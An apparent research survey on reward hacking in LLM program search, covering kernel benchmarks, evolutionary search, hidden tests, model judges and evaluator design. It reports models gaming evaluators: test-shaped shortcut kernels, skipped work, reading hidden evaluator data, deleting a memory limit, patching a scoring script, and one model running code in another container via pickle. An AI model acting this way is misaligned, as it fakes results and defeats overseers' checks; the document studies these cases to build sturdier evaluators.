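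Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites lowered the rate. One candidate is a reminder, which the final agent adds to every coding prompt, that hidden data will decide the score. The final agent also patches one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues reasonably treat this as a repair, but it means that an agent could affect how its own hidden score was calculated. They also warn that a worse agent can be promoted because of a lucky score, and that later rewrites then build on that agent.

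### How much speedup survives stricter tests?

*KernelBench-Verified*, from researchers at Meta and Stanford, makes two changes to the KernelBench test. It lets the PyTorch baseline use the faster TF32 format, and it requires each kernel to give correct results when the inputs are multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The usual test inputs all lie between 0 and 1.

Seven models wrote five kernels per task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43x over PyTorch under the original rules. Under the new rules it averaged 0.88x, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch.

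Most of this loss came from the fairer baseline, not from exploits. On the level 2 tasks, which combine several operations, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85. The hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

The most extreme exploit was on a task that sets negative numbers to zero. GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged, which gave the right answer because the test inputs contained no negative numbers, for a 374-fold speedup. It did this only when the input had exactly the test's dimensions, and otherwise ran a real kernel. Testing negative numbers at the original size exposed the exploit, which tests at other sizes would have missed.

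On 14% of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel failed on the hidden inputs. Some of these kernels had ordinary bugs, such as a variance formula that loses precision when inputs are large, so 14% isn't an exploit rate.

The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to look for exploits in the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed these by hand and classed four as exploits, or 0.9% of the 453. Claude flagged eight more on its own, and GPT-5.5 another 34. If all of those were exploits too, the rate would be about 10%, but most of GPT-5.5's flags concerned unusual inputs, such as values that are not numbers.

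Even the four are debatable. One kernel computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers and stops when a product reaches zero. With inputs between 0 and 1, this happens early because the product soon becomes too small for the computer to represent. Stopping is valid for ordinary inputs because zero times any finite number is zero, but the 4.3-fold speedup depends on the test data. Another kernel multiplies by the wrong element of a list, which looks more like a simple bug than an exploit. It passes because the task averages about a billion random values, so the error hardly changes the answer.

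Hari and colleagues at Nvidia applied a similar review to the archive of kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer. They chose 59 KernelBench problems, most of them relevant to language models. For each problem, they used a model judge to check the fastest kernel Sakana had marked as correct. If the judge rejected that kernel, they moved on to the next fastest.

The judge accepted a kernel for 52 problems, though 24 of these kernels had minor flaws. It rejected every candidate for five problems, and the archive had no correct kernel for the other two. The accepted kernels had an average speedup of 1.13, far less than Sakana had suggested at launch. Sakana had already corrected the average for a later system from 3.13 to 1.49.

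The judge read 450 kernels in all, so it rejected 398. That is probably less bad than it sounds, because about 350 of the rejections could come from the five tasks without an acceptable kernel. The archive has about 70 supposedly correct kernels per task.

The 1.13 is also based on speedups that Sakana had reported, as Hari and colleagues didn't run the kernels themselves. If the judge overlooked a kernel that skipped part of the computation, that kernel's false speedup is still in the average.

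In one of Hari and colleagues' own set-ups with GPT-5.2, the average speedup fell from 5.34 to 2.85 when they applied the same review and removed exploits and kernels that only called PyTorch.

### Evolution, repeated sampling or the model?

Exploits can arise without evolution. GPT-5.5 wrote the 374-fold kernel in a single attempt, without scores from earlier ones. But evolution can make exploits more common by building on the first one, and two recent papers offer some evidence of this.

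*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., September 2026) compared three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, running each one 40 times on five tasks, for 200 iterations per run. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions to finish as early as possible, with a score of 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + finishing time). EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 and scored 4,386, while AdaEvolve's best scored 21,277 by scheduling only three. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that every transaction appeared.

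Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this extreme exploit. A single run would have had a 5% chance of finding it, and three runs about a 15% chance. With all 40 runs, it was certain to be the reported result. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to do more runs, because extra runs expose flaws in the evaluator. That is true if someone inspects the winning program, but otherwise extra runs make a false result more likely.

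In October, the same researchers checked the winning programs and compared evolution with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison, with equal numbers of programs, is unfair. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

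Before the check, AdaEvolve's best score on the scheduling task was 5.06 times that of sampling, but without the exploits it was 1.02 times. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle.

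These leads may be underestimates, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had almost stopped improving. They also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's lead averaged 30% on the three computer-systems tasks.

The check also gives some of the few exploit counts for complete evolutionary runs:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
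|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Leaving out most transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data | Misstating the cost | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Points in a triangle | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The same three systems and the same model, GPT-5-mini, produced all these results, yet the rate ranged from zero to 18%. This suggests that the evaluator matters more than the search method. The evaluators for the last two tasks fully check the program's output.

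Once a run found an exploit, selection spread it. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the score it produced. Hari and colleagues saw the same pattern in coding agents, where later attempts tended to copy an exploit that an earlier attempt had used. They count these "inherited" cases separately.

Oved and colleagues don't measure whether evolution finds a first exploit more often than sampling does. They checked programs from both methods but report exploit counts only for evolution. The original ratio of 5.06 implies a best sampled score of about 4,200, so sampling had apparently not found the extreme exploit in 8,000 attempts. Evolution made 24,000 proposals and found it in three runs, or about once per 8,000 proposals. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would miss it 37% of the time, so sampling's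 failure to find it is very weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

The evidence on model ability is also mixed. In the workshop study's plain search, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest reward hacking rate on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%). In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, although nearly all models did equally well on the visible tests. Baronio and colleagues also link reward hacking to tasks that are too hard for the model.

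Hari and colleagues, by contrast, found more exploits with stronger models. Their main comparison is 306 excluded attempts for GPT-5.2 against 113 for GPT-5-mini, but the counts aren't directly comparable because only GPT-5.2 was using their new programming language. In their more informative breakdown by type, kernels that ignored the input and returned a fixed answer appeared more than 100 times in each GPT-5.2 set-up but rarely with the weaker models.

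These findings are compatible. Weaker models more often fail to do the whole task, which widens the gap between visible and hidden scores. Better models may therefore produce fewer false gains, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect because stronger models are better at finding what the evaluator will accept.

### What the record leaves out

No published rate comes from a representative sample of program searches. Researchers tend to write about exploits that are striking, funny or embarrassing, and probably fix many others without mentioning them. Those who measure a rate usually choose a field where they already suspect a problem. Most of the figures therefore come from GPU kernels, including the 14.5% of submissions that the SOL-ExecBench checks rejected. The measurements of how reward hacking changes over time come mostly from Weco AI, which used versions of its own search agent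 in all three studies.

Every count also omits undetected exploits. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the two model judges agreed on only six of the 48 kernels that at least one flagged, so a different pair might have flagged different kernels. Oved and colleagues reran programs to check their scores, but the reruns didn't expose programs that misstated the cost of a broadcast, because the evaluator calculated the same false cost each time. They found those programs only by comparing the prices each one submitted with those in the original network.

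## How should an evaluator for program search be built?

An evaluator for program search needs several layers of checks because each layer misses some exploits. The table lists six useful layers in the order a candidate program goes through them.

| Layer | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code that the candidate can't edit | Deleted limits, altered data or scoring rules | Tampering while the program runs |
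| A separate process for scoring | Overwritten answers, replaced clocks | Wrong outputs that the scoring rule accepts |
| An assertion for every requirement | Skipped work, broken budgets | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Varied and hidden inputs | Stored answers, shortcuts that suit only the test data | Flaws in the scoring rule, which affect every input |
| A plausibility limit on scores | Impossible results, whatever the cause | False gains small enough to be possible |
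| Independent re-evaluation | Lucky timings, flaws in the first evaluator | Mistakes that both evaluators share |

Evolutionary search also needs a way to keep a suspect program from becoming a parent while someone checks it.

### From the first edit to the final check

Resource limits should be set in code that the model cannot edit. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of program search for computer systems, describes a model that was allowed to rewrite a whole program and deleted the variable holding the GPU memory limit. The study recommends allowing only small edits to marked passages, which protects such a variable if the software enforces the markers. It is safer still for the evaluator to use its own copy of the limit, as Jin and colleagues' evaluator does with its data and loss function.

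Written rules are weaker. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) ran searches for GPU kernels on an Apple computer. One task description forbade kernels from hard-coding a test setting. The winning kernel read the setting at run time, as required, but switched to special code if the value matched the one used in the tests. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore backs up its instructions by running the evaluator as an isolated service where the benchmark allows it, and by filtering out any attempt by the agent to read evaluator files.

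Candidates that share a computer with the evaluator's files can read data that is meant to be hidden from them. This happened in an early run by Peng and colleagues, where the task was to find the equation behind such data. A crash report revealed where the evaluator was stored, and later candidates found the data, analysed it and returned the results in further error messages. One result, the frequency of a wave in the equation, then reached the other two islands through migration.

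Peng and colleagues replaced the affected runs, shortened the error messages and began to reject programs that opened files or imported anything except two mathematical modules. In the new runs, 14 submissions still tried to extract information, but none succeeded. Without operating-system isolation, this defence works only if the list of forbidden operations is complete.

The data passed between the two processes also matters. Lin and colleagues run each candidate in its own process but send the reference's outputs into that process, which protects later candidates more than it protects the answers. It is safer to send the candidate's output to a separate process and compare it there. Even then, the output's format can be dangerous. In early versions of the tasks in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, Claude Opus 5 got its own code to run in another container by sending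 it in Python's pickle format, which can execute code when the receiver opens it. An evaluator should accept only plain data of a fixed type and size.

The next step is to add assertions to the evaluator. *Let the Barbarians In* also describes a search for ways to spread work evenly among a language model's "experts", the parts that handle different inputs. One program achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. Oved and colleagues recommend storing a coverage number with every candidate, such as the share of transactions it scheduled, which adds almost no work during the run. When they checked coverage afterwards, they had to rerun old programs, and seven of the 120 winners on one task no longer ran.

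Varied inputs catch programs that fit the test too closely. In Gallego's experiments, 53 searches sped up their kernels by at least 5% on the tested settings, but 16 of those gains (30%) did not carry over to a setting the search had not used. Gallego traced nine of the failures to special code or tuning for the tested settings, three to patterns in the test data and two to wrong answers. The other two were sound improvements that could not show a gain because the hardware was already at its limit. One kernel was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the tested setting but 10% slower on the new one. Eight of the nine kernels specialized for the tested settings gave correct answers but ran slower than the original, so a held-out test has to measure speed as well as correctness.

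Whether special tuning counts as a fault depends on the task. Gallego's task descriptions asked for kernels that work with any setting. *KernelBench-Verified* varies the input values but not the input sizes, because writing a kernel for one size is normal practice.

A plausibility limit can be simple. In the circle-packing problem, the total area of the 26 circles can't exceed 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score is false. The limit wouldn't catch a program that gains a little by letting circles overlap slightly.

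The last layer is a second evaluator, which someone else should write from the task description without looking at the first. Rerunning the original evaluator is a weaker check because it repeats the same mistakes, as Oved and colleagues found with the false broadcast costs.

### Keeping an exploit out of the parent pool

In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) measured how much a search gains from inheritance. In 1,750 runs, they improved prompts and short programs either by editing the best version so far or by returning to the original each time. Editing the best version raised held-out accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across seven tasks, most of them designed so that the search had to learn rules from feedback. Inheritance passes on exploits just as well as real improvements, so an evaluator can harm the search either by accepting a parent that relies on an exploit or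 by rejecting a good one.

Quarantining a suspect program reduces both harms. The system keeps the program and its score on record, but does not use it as a parent, show it in prompts or copy it to other islands until the check is finished. The quarantine should also cover notes and summaries that agents share. In the run by Peng and colleagues, the leaked frequency would have been just as useful to other agents after the program that found it was gone.

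Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a check of this kind into Vesper, a program search system from the company NEC. One coding agent writes a candidate and the evaluator scores it. If the candidate passes, a second agent reads its code in a separate session and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates it flags can't become parents. The second agent always uses a cheap model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, even when a stronger model wrote the candidate.

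Vesper was tested on the circle-packing problem, with two runs per set-up and a budget of 40 million tokens each. The "best valid score" excludes scores above 3.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Highest recorded score | Best valid score | Candidates per run | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | over 10 billion | 2.63599 | 452 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 7.8% |
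| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.63586 | 110 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.62721 | 2.62721 | 101 | 0% |

The second agent clearly kept absurd scores out of the results. Ishibashi and colleagues also say that it improved the search with the stronger model, but the table doesn't support this. The best valid score was the same without the agent. On this problem, a limit of 2.88 in the evaluator would probably have worked as well. A second agent should be more useful against exploits with believable scores, but the experiment can't show how well it catches them. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many exploits the agent missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged.

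With the stronger model, the check reduced the number of candidates by 25%. The cost in money is probably smaller, since the cheap model's tokens cost about a ninth as much. With the weaker model, the second agent found no exploits and the best score was lower. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the lower score to the lost candidates, but losing nine of 110 seems too small a change to explain it, and with two runs per set-up, the difference could easily be due to chance.

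In another version, where the agents could also read a database of earlier attempts, the share of flagged programs rose from 7.8% to 16.6%. This may be chance too, or the agents may have learned tricks from exploits that had passed the check.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained to do machine-learning engineering. One exploit was to shuffle the sample answer file and submit it. To discourage exploits, a judge reads each program before it runs, and any program it flags gets a reward of −0.5 and is not run. A penalty suits reinforcement learning because the model can learn from a bad result. In an evolutionary archive, it is simpler to mark the program invalid, so that a high score can't outweigh the penalty.

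If an exploit is discovered only after it has spread, researchers can use the archive's parent links to find and remove its descendants. They should also repair the evaluator and rescore the remaining programs, because other lineages may have developed the same exploit independently. If too few programs remain, they can restart from a copy of the archive saved before the first exploit. Oved and colleagues had to drop three runs from their analysis because the exploit had filled the whole upper part of the archive.

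### Hidden or visible tests?

Hiding the tests makes targeted exploits harder. Ai and colleagues measured the effect of hiding the evaluator's code on a task that evolves a program for filtering noisy signals. They ran three set-ups with the code hidden and again with it visible, then tested the resulting programs on new kinds of signal and noise. EvoTrias is their own system, and CORAL is an earlier system based on coding agents.

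| System | Search tests: hidden | Search tests: visible | New signals: hidden | New signals: visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 | 0.793 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 | 0.789 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
| EvoTrias | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.741 | 0.721 |

Seeing the evaluator raised the search score by 0.093 on average, but raised the score on new signals by only 0.009. The losses of 0.02 could be due to chance, since each figure comes from three runs. CORAL with one agent kept about half of its gain on new signals, possibly because the code explained the scoring rule and also revealed the test cases. A sensible compromise is to publish the scoring rule but hide the test cases. On circle packing, where the test is the whole task, seeing the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%.

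An evaluator that hides too much can deprive the search of information it needs. In one of Yang and Shi's tasks, the search had to improve a prompt for sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories. The category names appeared only in reports of failed cases, so a score alone would have given almost no help in finding them. The original prompt scored zero. When the search was given up to four failed cases per round and an instruction to copy facts from them, it reached 86% on held-out questions.

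Agents can make up for some of the missing feedback by testing their own programs. In two scheduling and packing tasks, Peng and colleagues hid the test cases but described how they had generated them. For all three models they tried, agents that could create similar cases and experiment on them produced better programs, on average, than agents that couldn't.

Even a hidden test leaks a little information each time the search uses it. After the repair in Peng and colleagues' equation task, an agent recovered the wave's frequency by trying different values and watching the error score. That was a legitimate use of feedback, but a search can learn the quirks of a small test set in the same way. Gallego gives a formula for how far a measured score can exceed a program's true average score:

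r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) ÷ 2N)

Here B is the range of possible scores, N is the number of test cases, k is the number of bits of feedback, and β is the accepted chance that the error is larger than r. Telling the search only whether a candidate beat the previous best reveals one bit per candidate. With ten candidates, three test cases and β = 0.05, r is 1.33 times the whole range of scores, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range takes about 530 test cases, or about 35,000 if the search has 1,000 candidates. These are worst-case guarantees, and most searches will exploit the feedback less efficiently.

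The choice of hidden cases matters as well as their number. Three of Gallego's 12 cryptographic task descriptions accidentally named the held-out setting, and models wrote special code for it. After Gallego removed the names and reran those searches, all four special branches disappeared. One kernel's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68, so the leak had hidden a real failure. Models can also guess standard values, such as common hash lengths or powers of two. A grid 1,536 points wide exposed one kernel whose special code covered only widths of 1,024 and 2,048.

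One practical arrangement uses three sets of tests. The search gets detailed feedback from the first. A second, hidden set returns only pass or fail for candidates that are about to become parents, and the researchers replace its cases regularly. They use the third set once, after the search ends.

### When a model judge is wrong

Model judges can be very accurate on simple tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which tests for reward hacking on programming-contest problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known exploits when the problem was clear. But many judges missed exploits on a problem with an incorrect test case. The paper warns that larger codebases are probably harder to judge.

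*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found much worse results on longer coding sessions. Its benchmark has 517 artificial sessions, 268 of which contain an exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several. The measure penalises both missed exploits and false alarms, and random guessing on an even mix would score about 50%. The sessions were meant to be difficult, so models may do better on everyday exploits. Models did worst on exploits recognisable only by understanding the purpose of the code. Program search makes comparisons easy because the judge can read each candidate next to its parent.

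Adding a second judge is only a limited safeguard, because both judges can make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a sample of mostly difficult cases, and their labels matched the judges' in only 18 of the 23 cases where the two judges agreed.

Judges may also refuse to answer. *Incident-Arena* used four judges on 3,000 trials, but only 2,272 trials received scores from all four because the model providers refused some requests. The judges also differed in strictness. If a judge refuses to score a candidate, the candidate should stay in quarantine, because counting the refusal as a pass could let exploits through.

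False alarms are also a problem. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* gives more detail on the kernel that a leaderboard blocked over an ordinary setting. The blocked version processed about 423,000 elements per second, slightly fewer than the author's earlier version, which processed about 430,000, so it showed no suspicious gain.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and a judge catches 90% of exploits but wrongly flags 5% of legitimate programs. It will flag about 9 exploits and 50 legitimate programs, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct. If its errors are independent, it has a 35% chance of catching all ten exploits. An exploit it misses can be copied into child programs, where the judge will probably miss it again. It is therefore better to quarantine flagged programs than to delete them.

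### Slow checks and repeated repairs

Exact arithmetic and full re-execution are often too slow to use on every candidate. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and rechecked a program only if it would beat the best valid one so far. This took about six checks per run instead of 200. If each check takes ten minutes, that is one hour instead of 33. A live search could use the same rule, but an exploit that scores below the current best would not get the slow check and could still become a parent. Fast assertions should therefore run on every candidate.

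Repairing one flaw at a time often leaves related flaws open. In the cache project described in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a rule against deleting the slice would have blocked only one way of keeping too many tokens, whereas counting the tokens blocks all of them. It also helps to test the evaluator before the search begins on deliberately bad programs, such as ones that do nothing, return their input or exceed their budget. Researchers can add each new exploit to these tests and rerun them all after every repair.

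### Auditing a 40-fold gain

Suppose we use program search to speed up a program that finds the nearest depot for each of 100,000 delivery addresses. The reference program compares every address with all 5,000 depots and takes 8 seconds. After 600 candidates, the best speedup is 3-fold. Then a single edit cuts the time to 0.2 seconds, a 40-fold speedup over the reference.

The sudden jump is suspicious, so the researchers save the archive, quarantine the program and its children, and continue the search with other parents. They then check whether the result is possible. A computer can read 105,000 locations from memory in a few milliseconds, so 0.2 seconds is well within its limits.

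Next, they time the program in a new process where the reference has never run, so there are no leftover answers to reuse. The clock is outside that process, where the program can't tamper with it, and stops only when all the answers have arrived, so postponed work is counted. Twenty runs take between 0.19 and 0.21 seconds, which rules out a lucky timing. The program also gets every answer right on 100 new maps from the same generator, so it isn't returning stored answers.

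The researchers now compare the new program's code with its parent's. The new program divides the map into about 500 squares, with an average of ten depots in each. For each address, it searches only the surrounding square and the eight squares next to it, so it checks about 90 depots instead of 5,000, or 56 times fewer. Building the grid also takes some time, so a 40-fold speedup is believable.

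But the nearest depot could be outside those nine squares. This almost never happens on the evaluator's maps, which spread the depots evenly, but real depots cluster around cities. On a real map, the program chooses the wrong depot for 4% of addresses. The task was to find the nearest depot on any map, and the program had overfitted to evenly spread depots, so the researchers reject the 40-fold result.

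They add clustered maps to the evaluator, rescore the archive and resume the search. A later candidate keeps widening its search until no unsearched square could contain a closer depot. This method is always correct, and on the real map it is 11 times as fast as the reference. A colleague writes a second evaluator from the task description, gets the same answers and measures the program at 10.8 times the reference's speed. The colleague also times a standard library routine for the same job and finds it 9 times as fast as the reference. The researchers accept the new program and report that it is about 20% faster than the library on that map.
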